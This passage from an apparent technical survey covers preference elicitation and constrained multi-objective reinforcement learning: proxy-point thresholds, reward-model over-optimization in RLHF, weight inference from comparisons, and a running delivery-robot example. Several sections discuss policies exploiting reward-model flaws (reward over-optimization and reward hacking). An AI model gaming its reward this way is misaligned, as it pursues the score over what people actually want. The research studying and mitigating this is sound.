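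ξ-PPO and μ-PPO achieved the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The intent reward under μ-PPO kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain the gap. All-PPO did worse, and in one run its multipliers and rewards swung widely, as in the tasks that the ReLOAD paper studied. The comparison with ordinary PPO was reasonably fair, because PPO used the best fixed weights from ten preliminary runs, the same number that the constrained methods needed to find the proxy points. When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO, whose weights suited only the original length.

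The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When the team lowered both by 10 per cent, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. When they raised both by 10 per cent, the model couldn't satisfy the constraints without going past the useful range of the rewards, and the evaluation score was worse.

Ten preliminary runs are expensive, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds within a single run. They used the Nelder-Mead method, which needs only the evaluation scores and no gradients. For two rewards, it works like this:

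1. The program picks three pairs of thresholds near the original model's scores. It trains the model towards each pair with ξ-PPO and records the evaluation score.
2. It discards the worst pair and tries its mirror image on the far side of the other two. If the worst pair is (0.44, 0.16) and the others are (0.46, 0.18) and (0.44, 0.20), the next one to try is (0.46, 0.22).
3. If the new pair is very good, the program goes further in that direction. If it is bad, the program tries a point closer in.

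Each pair is limited to an eighth of the run because some pairs are impossible to reach. The search found a good model in 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for the ten preliminary runs and the final run together. Some runs ended at a pair that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The researchers also point out that the range of achievable pairs was small, so the starting pairs may already have included a decent one.

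The search makes the preliminary runs unnecessary, but it still needs a trusted score. If human raters supplied that score, someone would have to stop the training repeatedly to collect new ratings.

### A test with a learned reward model

METEOR is a fixed formula, whereas most chatbots are trained with reward models fitted to comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ξ-PPO with reward models of this kind. A large "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters, and three smaller reward models were trained on its judgements. The policy was Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

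This version had only one reward, so joint proxy points didn't apply. The team located the proxy point in several runs and used the lowest value to be safe. They also replaced the smooth function that keeps multipliers between −1 and 1 with a simple cut-off, because the smooth function made the multiplier react too slowly in a short run.

The constraint held the predicted reward near its threshold, as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the predicted reward alone may not be enough to tell when training has gone too far.

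Their explanation is that a reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar answers, and that two policies with the same average score can produce different numbers of them. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 76 per cent of comparisons when answers contained only tokens that were plausible in its training data, and on 58 per cent for other answers. Their method therefore gives the lowest possible value to any token whose estimated probability in the training data is below 0.0001. It reached a higher gold reward than ξ-PPO with all three reward models.

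The comparison comes from the designers of the rival method, and choosing the lowest proxy point limited how much ξ-PPO could gain. Their objection still holds because it concerns what happened after the threshold was reached. The rival method also has a threshold, but on familiarity instead of reward.

A similar limit can apply after training. When a program writes many candidate answers and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, adding candidates makes it more likely that the chosen answer scores well because of a flaw in the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes methods that tune how widely the program searches, so that it stops before this happens.

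### Reading the requirement from examples

A person who can't state a threshold may still recognise behaviour that respects it. Lin and colleagues give the example of driving data, where picking out some cautious drives is easier than working out which weights or limits would produce them. Their method, Preference Distribution Offline Adaptation (PDOA), assumes that meters record every reward and cost, and that only the desired trade-off is unknown. It has four steps:

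1. Using recorded data, the program trains a single policy network that takes a weight vector as an input and can behave differently for each one. Costs count as negative rewards, so a constraint's multiplier becomes one more weight.
2. Someone supplies demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Each demonstration is a single step, with the state, the action, the next state and the measured rewards and costs.
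3. The program looks for weights that explain the demonstrations. A weight vector fits well if the policy for those weights would probably take the same actions, if its predicted returns agree with the recorded rewards, and if similar weights were common in the training data. The result is a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for the weight on each objective i.
4. The program raises the weight on every constrained objective to allow for error, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and runs the policy with them.

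The policy network itself doesn't change after the first step. The raised weight in the last step is

bᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ × φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution. This is the average of the highest fraction α of the plausible weights. With α = 1 there is no increase, and a smaller α makes the method more cautious. More demonstrations reduce σᵢ, so the increase shrinks as the evidence grows.

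Suppose the estimated weight on the robot's economy is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the weight on speed is 0.70. The robot would choose A, its fastest and least economical policy, because B is better only when the economy weight exceeds 1/3. With α = 0.5, the economy weight rises to 0.34, or 0.327 after rescaling, and the robot still chooses A. With α = 0.1, it rises to 0.388, or 0.356 after rescaling, and the robot switches to B.

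Lin and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. One set of tasks had a reward and a cost, with six thresholds that the method wasn't given, and another had two rewards and a speed limit. On the tasks with a single reward, the better of two versions performed close to CDT, a method that was given the true thresholds, and broke few constraints even when the thresholds were tight. The other version did poorly there because it relies on accurate predictions of the achievable return, which are hard to learn from data full of mediocre behaviour. Training a copied policy further on the demonstrations hardly changed its behaviour.

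Even 16 demonstrations were enough for fairly safe and varied behaviour, and smaller values of α reduced the remaining violations. But the demonstrations came from existing datasets, and the researchers acknowledge that preparing them may take human expertise.

The method recovers only weights, and different thresholds can lead to the same weights. This happens with the two robot operators, one of whom requires an economy of 2 and the other 6. Even a slight increase in the weight on economy gives both operators B, which meets both requirements, but the first operator loses 2.5 points of speed. The problem is smaller when the front is smooth and each threshold has its own weights, as may be roughly true of simulated robots.

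You also can't tell from demonstrations whether a choice reflects a requirement or a habit. If a careful operator always uses B, then an economy of 7 is acceptable, but 4 might have been acceptable too.

### When the cost itself is unknown

If the cost isn't measured, the learner has to infer what is forbidden as well as how much is allowed. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers this from demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator was trying to maximise a known reward. If an expert driver passes up a faster route, the learner infers that a constraint ruled it out. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the usual loop. A policy maximises the reward under the current guess at the constraint, and a classifier then learns to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits.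 The next round assigns a higher cost to states that only the policy visits.

Even this loop requires the user to set a cost threshold. It may also learn the wrong constraint, since several can explain the same demonstrations. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) acknowledges this, although its method learned constraints close to the true ones in simple tests.

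More recent methods relax other requirements. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) estimates how promising each action is from both its reward and its apparent safety, because being too cautious would give up rewards that the demonstrator earned. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) needs no examples of unsafe behaviour. When demonstrations are not enough, it uses a learned model of the environment to generate extra training examples.

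### Asking what is acceptable

Questions can settle what demonstrations leave open, because the learner can ask about behaviour that a careful demonstrator would never show. In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) study how to ask as few questions as possible. One of their examples is a manufacturer who wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95 per cent of customers like. The manufacturer can easily calculate calories from a recipe, but has to bake the cookie to find out whether people like it.

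The learner has a fixed list of options and knows the reward of each. A list of d numbers, its features, describes each option. The constraint value is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights, so a test of one option also gives information about others. If the threshold is unknown too, it becomes one more constant to estimate in the sum. The algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), repeats these steps:

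1. For each option, it calculates a range that very probably contains the true constraint value.
2. It sets aside options whose whole range is on one side of the threshold, since it already knows whether these are acceptable. It also sets aside any option with a lower reward than the best one known to be acceptable.
3. It chooses tests that shrink the widest range among the remaining options.

When no options remain, the algorithm returns the acceptable option with the highest reward. In the robot's case, suppose customers judge whether each policy is acceptable, and they have already judged B acceptable. C is slower than B, so the algorithm never needs to ask whether C is acceptable. Only A and D remain, and if A is acceptable, the algorithm can skip D too.

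Lindner and colleagues prove the minimum number of tests any method needs. It depends only on options at least as rewarding as the correct answer, and grows with the square of the ratio of the learner's uncertainty about an option to that option's distance from the threshold. In the worst case, it is the number of features divided by the square of the smallest distance. With ten features and a smallest distance of 0.1, that is 1,000 tests, and halving the distance raises it to 4,000. ACOL matches this worst case apart from logarithmic factors, and usually needs far fewer tests.

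In a driving simulation, the learner chose between ready-made controllers and received only yes-or-no answers. ACOL needed fewer tests than the alternatives, but still about 100,000. Using narrower ranges reduced this to about 1,000, which is a lot to ask of human passengers. The proofs don't support this change, but ACOL still found the right controller as long as the ranges weren't too narrow.

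ACOL may test unacceptable options, which is fine in a simulator but not on a road. Allowing these tests makes it faster. In a small experiment with ten options, a method that tested only options already known to be acceptable needed many more tests, and it got stuck in all the other experiments.

The same simulation gives a reason to prefer constraints even when they are expensive to learn. Lindner and colleagues expressed rules such as keeping a distance from other cars in two ways, as a constraint and as a penalty on the reward. They then changed the situation:

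- **A new goal.** The car had to pull over instead of holding its speed. The old penalty was too strong, and the car didn't complete the task.
- **A blocked road.** Three vehicles stood in the way. The penalised car tried to drive between them to keep up its speed, while the constrained car stopped.

The penalty needed a different size in each situation, whereas the constraint worked in all of them unchanged. As with the delivery robot and the pavement, a large enough benefit can outweigh a fixed penalty. Even with the smallest penalty that kept it within the rules, the car earned less reward than it did with the constraint. The result assumes that what people find acceptable stays the same. If the delivery robot's shift became longer, an economy of 4 would no longer be enough.

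People can also answer in their own words. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) treats a user's remarks as evidence about a hidden set of hard requirements. The program collects possible requirements in a tree. Each branch leaves a smaller set of acceptable options, and the program tests and refines these sets. A complaint such as "it arrived cold" can reveal a requirement that no yes-or-no question had covered.

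### Learning a cost and its limit together

Comparisons can replace the features that ACOL needs. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost function from comparisons of whole trajectories and from labels that mark each trajectory as safe or unsafe. They treat a label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory whose cost is exactly at the limit. If this trajectory has a learned cost of zero, the probability that a person calls another trajectory safe is 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ)), where Ĉ is that trajectory's learned cost. The threshold is then always zero, so nobody has to specify it.

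Safe RLHF uses its labels in much the same way, but Li, Ruan and Geng found that a cost model can label every run correctly and still get the average cost wrong, and the constraint limits the average. Suppose the limit is 20, nine runs cost 15 each, and a tenth, in which one collision leads to several more, costs 115. The average is 25, above the limit. A model that assigns −1 to each of the nine safe runs and 5 to the tenth puts every run on the correct side of zero, but its average is −0.4, so training treats the constraint as satisfied.

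The remedy is a "dead zone" above the limit. The model must give unsafe trajectories a cost above a margin δ, not just above zero, which raises the average cost whenever some trajectories are unsafe. During training, people label a few new trajectories, and the program adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the actual share.

The table shows results for three simulated navigation tasks. Each cell gives the true cost, which should not exceed the limit, followed by the return.

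| Task | Limit | True cost function known | Learned without dead zone | Learned with dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 27.0 / 24.3 | 18.5 / 23.4 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 / 4.8 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 34.9 / 3.2 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 / 9.0 | 50.8 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 |

The agent exceeded the limit by 20 to 35 per cent without the dead zone. Adding it kept the cost just below the limit, but return fell slightly on two tasks and more on Push. In three walking tasks with speed limits, the standard model came much closer to the limit, so the weakness seems to matter most where one accident leads to others.

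However, the designer also has to choose the margin, δ. A δ of 1 worked best at the start of training, while 0.1 was too small and 2 made the agent too cautious. These differences were visible because the simulator provided the true costs. A designer with only labels and comparisons could check which runs the model classifies as unsafe, but not whether its average cost is right.

The method also requires people to judge safety separately from success at the task. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) calls this unrealistic and uses comparisons in which each person mixes several unknown aims.

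### What people have to supply

The methods differ most in what they ask of people and in what must already be measurable.

| Method | People supply | The designer already has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for proxy points | Repeated quality ratings during training | A reward model for each objective | A threshold for each reward model |
| PDOA | A few steps of acceptable behaviour | Meters for every reward and cost, and varied recorded data | Weights that imitate the requirement |
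| ACOL | Judgements of options that the algorithm picks | The reward, the features and a list of options | The best acceptable option |
| Dead-zone method | Comparisons and safety labels for whole runs | The reward | A cost function with its limit at zero |

The delivery robot's battery has a meter, so a few acceptable runs would probably be the easiest source of an economy threshold. The operator could even skip PDOA, measure the economy of those runs and use the lowest value as the threshold. No meter measures "considerate driving", so its threshold would need to come from labels or questions.

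Human error is a bigger problem when asking people about thresholds than the experiments suggest. Li, Ruan and Geng assume that feedback contains no mistakes. Lindner and colleagues allow for random errors, but not for a person whose standard changes from day to day. The most useful questions are about behaviour close to the threshold, where people are most likely to disagree with each other or with their own earlier answers.

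## Can a person's weights be inferred when the objectives are known?

A threshold suits an operator who knows how much economy is enough. Other operators have no such limit, but would give up speed for economy at some rate they can't state. If meters record both objectives, the learner only has to find this rate. For the delivery robot, a single number determines it, the weight w on speed.

### Each answer narrows the range

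Suppose the operator always prefers the policy with the higher weighted sum. B's weighted sum is 7 at every weight w, A's is 1 + 9w and C's is 10 − 9w. If the operator prefers B to A, w must be below 2/3, and if the operator prefers B to C, w must be above 1/3.

In general, a person who prefers returns x to returns y has weights that satisfy

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … ≥ 0

With three objectives, the possible weight vectors form a triangle. Each question divides the triangle with a straight line, and the answer rules out all the weight vectors on one side. Because x and y are known, the learner can calculate where the line will fall before asking the question.

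After the operator has preferred B to both A and C, a third question comparing A with C can't change what the robot does. The answer would split the remaining range at exactly 1/2, but B is the best policy on both sides of that point. The same question would have been useful at the start, when either answer would have ruled out one of the two policies.

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) argue that many methods waste questions because they try to reduce uncertainty about the weights. In a driving simulator, the researchers drew 3,000 random weight vectors and measured how far each was from a user's true weights, and how much worse its best path was for that user than the best path under the true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths took only a few distinct values, because many different weights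 led to nearly the same driving.

Their method therefore chooses questions by regret, which measures how much a person would lose if the robot settled on one path when another was right. The robot would first ask the person to compare A with C, because someone who cares only about speed finds A ten times as good as C, while someone who cares only about economy finds C ten times as good as A. Once the answers leave B as the only candidate, no pair has any regret and the robot can stop asking. In simulations, this method learned the desired behaviour from fewer questions than a leading alternative. The questions were also easier to answer, because the two paths usually differed a lot in value to the user.

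A wasted question can become useful later if the options change. Suppose a better battery makes a new policy possible, with a speed of 8.5 and an economy of 5.5. The new policy beats B only if w is above 1/2, and comparing A with C would have revealed whether it is.

### Allowing for mistakes

People sometimes choose the worse option, so a learner should not rule out weights because of one answer. It can instead keep a probability for each possible weight and update it after every answer using Bayes' rule. The learner multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with that weight would give that answer, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

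Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the operator answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance that the operator prefers B to A is 99 per cent if w is 0.2, 82 per cent if it is 0.5 and 23 per cent if it is 0.8.

| Weight on speed | Best policy | Before any answer | After "B over A" | After "B over C" as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | C | 33% | 48% | 20% |
| 0.5 | B | 33% | 40% | 59% |
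| 0.8 | A | 33% | 11% | 20% |

The average weight after both answers is 0.5, so B has the highest expected worth. Comparing A with C next still can't change this choice, because the average would stay between 1/3 and 2/3 whatever the answer. Repeating the first question could change it, because if the operator now preferred A to B, the average would rise to 0.672, just enough to make A the better choice.

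### How many questions does it take?

Comparing the robot's four policies can only show whether w is above or below 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. To measure it more finely, the learner needs to know how much better one policy is than another, and a plain comparison doesn't reveal that. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, solve this by mixing policies with a "do nothing" policy that scores zero on every objective. Their method has three steps:

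1. The program finds the best policy for each objective alone, and the user compares these policies. The winner becomes the benchmark. The program then picks further policies whose returns are as different as possible from those it already has.
2. For each of these policies, the program searches for the mixture of benchmark and "do nothing" that the user finds equally good. If the other policy is better than the benchmark, the program dilutes that policy instead.
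3. Each match gives an equation for the weights, and the program solves the equations together.

For an operator with a w of 0.6, A is worth 6.4 and C is worth 4.6. A becomes the benchmark. The program asks the operator to choose between C and a robot that uses A half the time and otherwise stays in the depot. This mixture is worth 3.2, so the operator chooses C. The program then tries A 75 per cent of the time, and keeps halving the range. The fifth mixture uses A about 72 per cent of the time, and the operator can't tell whether it is better or worse than C. So 0.72 × (1 + 9w) is about 10 − 9w, which means w is about 0.6.

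For k objectives, the number of comparisons is at most proportional to k log(k/ε), where ε is the smallest difference in worth that the user can notice. A user who can notice differences ten times smaller needs to make only three or four more comparisons per objective.

The guarantee about the resulting policy is weaker. Its shortfall from the user's best policy is at most proportional to the cube root of ε, so if the user could detect differences a thousand times smaller, the bound would tighten only tenfold. In the basic version, the bound also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A second version avoids the exponential growth but needs a setting that depends on ε. Shao and colleagues don't know whether the cube root is the best possible.

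People can't judge a policy from a list of states and actions, and a single trajectory can mislead them. A policy whose trajectories are either very good or very bad may look better or worse than a consistently mediocre one, depending on which trajectory the user sees. Shao and colleagues prove that, with k objectives, k + 1 trajectories, each assigned a probability, are enough to reproduce a policy's expected returns exactly. For example, a user could compare a train to the airport that always takes an hour with a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours otherwise. A random sample of trips could leave out the three-hour drive.

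The theory assumes that users never make mistakes about differences larger than ε, that they judge gambles by their average value, and that the program already knows how the environment works. "Do nothing" can also be awkward to define. For example, a robot that stays in the depot uses no battery, but the method requires it to score zero on economy.

### Inferring weights for a trained robot

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) tested weight inference with real people. They first trained a single policy that takes a weight vector as input, as PDOA does (a later section covers such policies). Personalising the robot then only requires finding the right weights, without further training.

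In the main task, a robot searched simulated houses for an object. Its five objectives were saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and staying safe. The researchers inferred the weights in several ways:

- **Demonstration.** A person steers the robot once, and the program looks for the weights under which the policy would most probably have taken the same actions.
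- **Pairs.** A person compares two trajectories at a time, and the program fits the weights with the Bradley-Terry formula.
- **Groups.** A person compares two groups of trajectories. The robot produced all the trajectories in a group with the same weights.
- **Words.** A person describes what they want, and ChatGPT turns the description into weights.

The study compared the inferred weights with weights chosen by experts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors have the same proportions. People also viewed trajectories the robot had produced for different scenarios and chose which one suited a given scenario. If the behaviour had nothing to do with the scenarios, they would choose the right trajectory about half the time.

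| What people supplied | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 0.71 | 56% |
| 50 comparisons of pairs | 0.36 | 55% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.94 | 65% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.86 | 59% |
| 1 description in words | 0.61 | 60% |

After 50 pairwise comparisons, the inferred weights were less similar to the true weights than a guess of equal weights, which always has a similarity of at least 0.45 when there are five objectives. Similarity reached 0.90 only after 500 pairwise comparisons. These results may be partly because Hwang and colleagues chose the trajectories at random rather than selecting informative comparisons.

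Groups worked much better, even though people saw the same number of trajectories, 100, in all three comparison rows of the table. One likely reason is that a group gives a better idea of how the robot behaves on average, which is also why Shao and colleagues show several trajectories at once.

Words gave less accurate weights than the demonstration but a higher win rate. This fits Wilde and colleagues' argument that errors in the weights are a poor guide to errors in behaviour. Even the best win rate was only 15 points above chance, so very accurate weights did not guarantee that people could recognise the intended behaviour.

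AMPLe, a method described in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), applies the same idea to language models. It infers a user's weights from comparisons on several dimensions and uses them to personalise the model's answers rather than to train the model.

### Asking questions during training

Training one policy for every possible weighting takes effort that is wasted if the user wants only one of them. Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the answers to steer the training instead:

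1. The program trains several policies with evenly spaced weights, six for two objectives or 21 for three. The questions start only after this, because early policies are so far from the Pareto front that comparing them can mislead.
2. A decision maker compares two of the policies.
3. The program updates its estimate of how much the decision maker values each combination of returns. The estimate is a Gaussian process, a flexible model that also indicates how uncertain it is about each value.
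4. The program keeps the policies that seem most promising, shifts the training weights towards theirs, and trains further. It then returns to step 2.

Li and Guo tested this on seven simulated robot tasks and one task involving a group of small power grids. Their method usually came at least as close to the decision maker's goal as methods that explore the whole Pareto front, and it produced far fewer irrelevant policies. They asked 40 questions by default. Asking 20 usually worked about as well, but asking ten made the results much worse on some tasks.

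They also replaced the Gaussian process with a method that learns a weight vector. On a simulated humanoid whose user cared only about speed, the best policy ended 9.2 units from the goal, compared with 2.4 for the original method. On a four-legged robot, the results were nearly the same, at 7.75 and 7.71 respectively. They conclude that learning weights is less reliable than learning the value of the returns directly.

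This is only weak evidence against the idea that weights can describe what people want. The decision maker was a program that judged results by a single objective, and weights can describe that preference exactly. The poor results therefore probably come from how the rival method found and used its weights. When the program had a milder preference of roughly 70 to 30, the original method found suitable compromises on most tasks, but on the four-legged robot it favoured the less important objective too much.

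A language model can supply the objectives. In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)*, Liu, Kong and Zhang (2026) use one to write several reward functions for a robot task, then fit the weights to people's comparisons. When the weights change, the program updates the existing policy rather than retraining it from scratch. A term added to each update keeps the policy moving along the Pareto front, so that improving one objective doesn't needlessly damage another.

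The experiments covered four tasks with robot arms, such as unlocking a door, with five runs each. The robot did about as well as one trained on an expert's reward function in two tasks, and did better at opening a cabinet. The abstract doesn't give the number of comparisons used or show how well the robot would have done with equal weights, so it is unclear how much the comparisons helped.

### What if an objective is missing?

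All these methods assume that the list of objectives includes everything the person cares about. Suppose B's motor is loud, and no meter records noise. An operator with a w of 0.6 counts the noise as a loss of one point, so B is worth 6 to them and A is worth 6.4. They choose A, and the learner infers that w is above 2/3. The robot then uses A, which is the right policy for this operator while the motor is loud. If someone fits a quieter motor, B becomes the better choice again, but the robot keeps using A because its estimate of w is too high.

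Wilde and colleagues recognise that users may consider features outside the model, and treat the resulting answers as random errors. But the operator would give the same answer every time, so asking again wouldn't help. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, mention methods that check how well any set of weights can explain a person's behaviour and raise a warning if none can. These methods would not raise a warning here, because a w of 0.7 explains all the operator's choices among A, B and C. The learner would have to discover the missing objective, which is a harder problem.

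Even when the list of objectives is complete, people may not consider every objective when they judge. Merker and colleagues study a robot arm that first learns from demonstrations. Someone who shows it how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot then infers that distance from people doesn't matter, and it has to use its first questions to correct this mistake.

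In their remedy, the robot first sorts the objectives into those the person demonstrated well, those the person neglected in the demonstrations, and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps its weight estimates for the first group, discards them for the second, and assumes weights near zero for the third. It then asks the person the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected objectives, so the questions focus on them.

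In simulations, the robot could obtain 13 per cent more reward on average after five questions than with the standard method. The largest gain was 31 per cent, after four questions in a case with two neglected objectives. The robot can also tell the person which objective to focus on. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected starting estimates and this instruction improved what the robot learned from ten questions, and combining them worked best. But the researchers told the robot which objective had been neglected, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot identifies the wrong one.

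The instruction also has a drawback. A person who thinks only about distance from people doesn't reveal how much it matters compared with keeping the mug upright, and the weights are supposed to capture that comparison. In simulations with one neglected objective, the instruction helped at first, but the results got worse after more questions. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named objective over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but haven't tested this.

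### What if people don't add up weighted scores?

An operator who wants the fastest policy with an economy of at least 3 will prefer D to both A and B. But D scores lower than at least one of them at every weight, so no weight fits both answers. A learner that allows for mistakes will treat at least one of the answers as an error and will never recommend D.

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, assume only that more of any objective is never worse, not that value is a weighted sum. Like Li and Guo later, they use a Gaussian process to estimate the value of each combination of returns. Before each question, the program looks for an option that might improve on the best one so far.

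Fitting a flexible model takes more information than fitting a weight vector, so Zintgraf and colleagues add some without asking the user more questions. The program starts from the guess that all objectives count equally and that their values simply add up. It also includes made-up comparisons with obvious answers. For the robot, any policy is better than one whose speed and economy are both 1, and worse than one where both are 10. The initial guess helped a lot during the first few questions but had to be removed later because it kept the model too close to a weighted sum.

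*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) builds in the same assumption differently, by making the estimated value unlikely to fall as an objective improves.

Zintgraf and colleagues also found that asking users to rank options works better than the usual procedure, in which the user compares two options and then compares the winner with a new one. If the first option keeps winning, the user never reveals how the others compare with each other. With ranking, the user keeps an ordered list and inserts each new option in its place. The program still learns from the same number of pairs, but they now determine a complete order. Ranking gave more accurate models in experiments with simulated and human users, and people liked it best. The researchers also used their approach in a traffic regulation project with the city of Amsterdam.

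Linear weights are still a good choice when only a few questions can be asked, because there are few numbers to learn. A sensible compromise is to start with linear weights and switch to a more flexible model if the answers keep contradicting each other, as this operator's would.

### What if the weights change?

Hwang and colleagues assume that a person's weights stay constant, but their examples show that the weights can change quickly. Someone searching for an object at midnight, with a child asleep nearby, cares most that the robot avoids collisions, while the same person in a hurry cares only about time. If the learner knows the situation, it can keep separate weights for each situation, but this multiplies the number of questions it has to ask.

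Unannounced changes are harder to handle because the Bayesian update gives old answers as much influence as new ones. Suppose an operator with a w of 0.5 compares A and B 20 times, and then their w rises to 0.8. If the learner considers only these two values, it will typically need about 19 more answers before it assigns them equal probability. Giving old answers less influence would speed this up, but the learner would then have to keep asking questions even when nothing had changed.

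Zintgraf and colleagues cite research showing that the scores people give vary with their mood, and that comparisons are usually more consistent over time. Liu, Kong and Zhang suggest that their method suits changing preferences because it refits the weights throughout training, but their four tasks don't test this. Li and Guo assume that the decision maker stays consistent throughout, and describe detecting and adapting to changes as an open problem.

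## Can the objectives themselves be learned from comparisons?

Inferring a person's weights takes few questions when every objective can be measured, because only the weights are unknown. Considerate driving, for example, can't be measured directly, so the learner has to infer that objective's reward function as well, and ordinary comparisons don't separate it from speed. Researchers have tried three remedies: telling the person which weights to use, fitting a separate reward model for each person, and assuming that the person balances the objectives by a fixed rule of fairness.

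### Putting the weights into the question

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, attach a weight vector to every question. Their method, Pb-MORL, shows the teacher two segments and asks which is better if, say, speed counts 0.8 and economy 0.2. The reward model has one output per objective. If R̂₁ and R̂₂ are the lists of discounted predicted rewards over the two segments, then

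P(first preferred, given w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(R̂₁ − R̂₂)))

where w·(R̂₁ − R̂₂) is the weighted sum of the differences. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over weights as well as pairs.

Changing the weights is what separates the objectives. Take one run under policy A and one under B, and suppose there are no meters. From many answers, the program works out that B is ahead by 1.5 when the weights are equal, and that A is ahead by 1.2 when speed counts 0.8. If x is A's lead in speed and y its lead in economy, then

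0.5x + 0.5y = −1.5 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 1.2

so x is 3 and y is −6, as the meters would have shown. A teacher who always answers with their own hidden weights provides only one such equation, and the weights in it are unknown too.

During training, Pb-MORL keeps collecting answers and updating the reward model. It uses envelope Q-learning, an existing multi-objective algorithm, to train a single policy that takes the weight vector as an input.

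### Which policies can the answers reveal?

Mu and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher's answers are enough to find the Pareto front. This teacher can compare any two segments under any weights and is always consistent. The program tries a fine grid of weights and keeps the policy the teacher prefers at each one. If the segments are long enough, every policy it keeps is Pareto optimal. If the front is convex, the program finds all of it. The robot's front isn't convex unless mixtures are allowed, so the program would find A, B and C but miss D.

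A second theorem covers fronts of any shape and uses only questions about one objective at a time. For the robot, asking which policy in each of the six pairs is faster and which is more economical takes 12 answers and shows that all four policies are on the front. But this only sorts existing policies. Pb-MORL's training maximises a weighted sum, so D would never be its target.

The proofs assume two conditions, one of which is that a small enough change in the weights never changes the best policy. The robot example violates this condition at a speed weight of 2/3, where A overtakes B. The grid still finds A, B and C because each is best over a wide range of weights. It would miss a policy that is best only between two grid points, as probably happened with the evenly spaced weights in Deep Sea Treasure.

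The other condition is that the segments must be long enough that what happens after they end can't reverse the ranking. If γ is 0.99, rewards are at most 1 per step and the two segments differ by 1 in return, the proof requires segments of about 530 steps. This is a worst case, but the experiments used segments of three to ten steps. The segments always covered a whole episode in only one task, where every episode lasts six steps.

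### Could a person answer such a question?

The teacher in these experiments was a script that calculated each segment's true returns and compared the weighted sums. A person can't do this for considerateness, because weighting speed at 0.37 and considerateness at 0.63 requires knowing how much considerateness makes one unit, and no unit exists until the reward model has been fitted. The robot's operator got B or A from the same equal weights, depending on the units used for economy. So when an objective is unmeasured, the question of which segment has the higher weighted sum has no definite answer unless all the weight is on one objective, as in "Which run was more considerate?", which needs no units.

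The number of questions is also a problem. In each round of feedback, the script gave 3,000 answers, judging 300 pairs under ten weight vectors each. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues' raters needed, one round would take a person about two and a half to four hours, and training has many rounds. Mu and colleagues accept that their assumptions may not hold in practice, and suggest choosing the questions more carefully.

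People seem able to judge one quality at a time. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators watched two videos of a robot, wrote down the qualities that mattered, such as speed or hygiene, and chose the better video on each. For a task where the robot moves toast onto a plate, 295 pairs of videos produced more than 1,477 labels for qualities under 41 different names. An overall judgement would often have been hard, for example when one robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops it.

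Each label took less time than an overall judgement, because people watched the videos once and then gave about five labels. On four tasks with real robots, the resulting policies did 38 percentage points better than the next best method. The benefit was less consistent in simulation. With the same number of comparisons, the robot rearranged objects correctly 84 per cent of the time using separate labels and 79 per cent using overall labels, a difference within the margin of error. Separate labels helped much more in a task that required combining the speed of some demonstrations with the target of others.

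Labels like these contain no information about trade-offs. Torne and colleagues train a policy that takes a target score for each quality, so someone still has to choose the targets. Drago and colleagues also object that asking about one objective, or one stated weighting, effectively reduces the problem to a single objective. In their own setup, the teacher may instead answer "incomparable", but this limits which objectives the learner can identify, as the next section explains.

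### Scoring a whole set of policies

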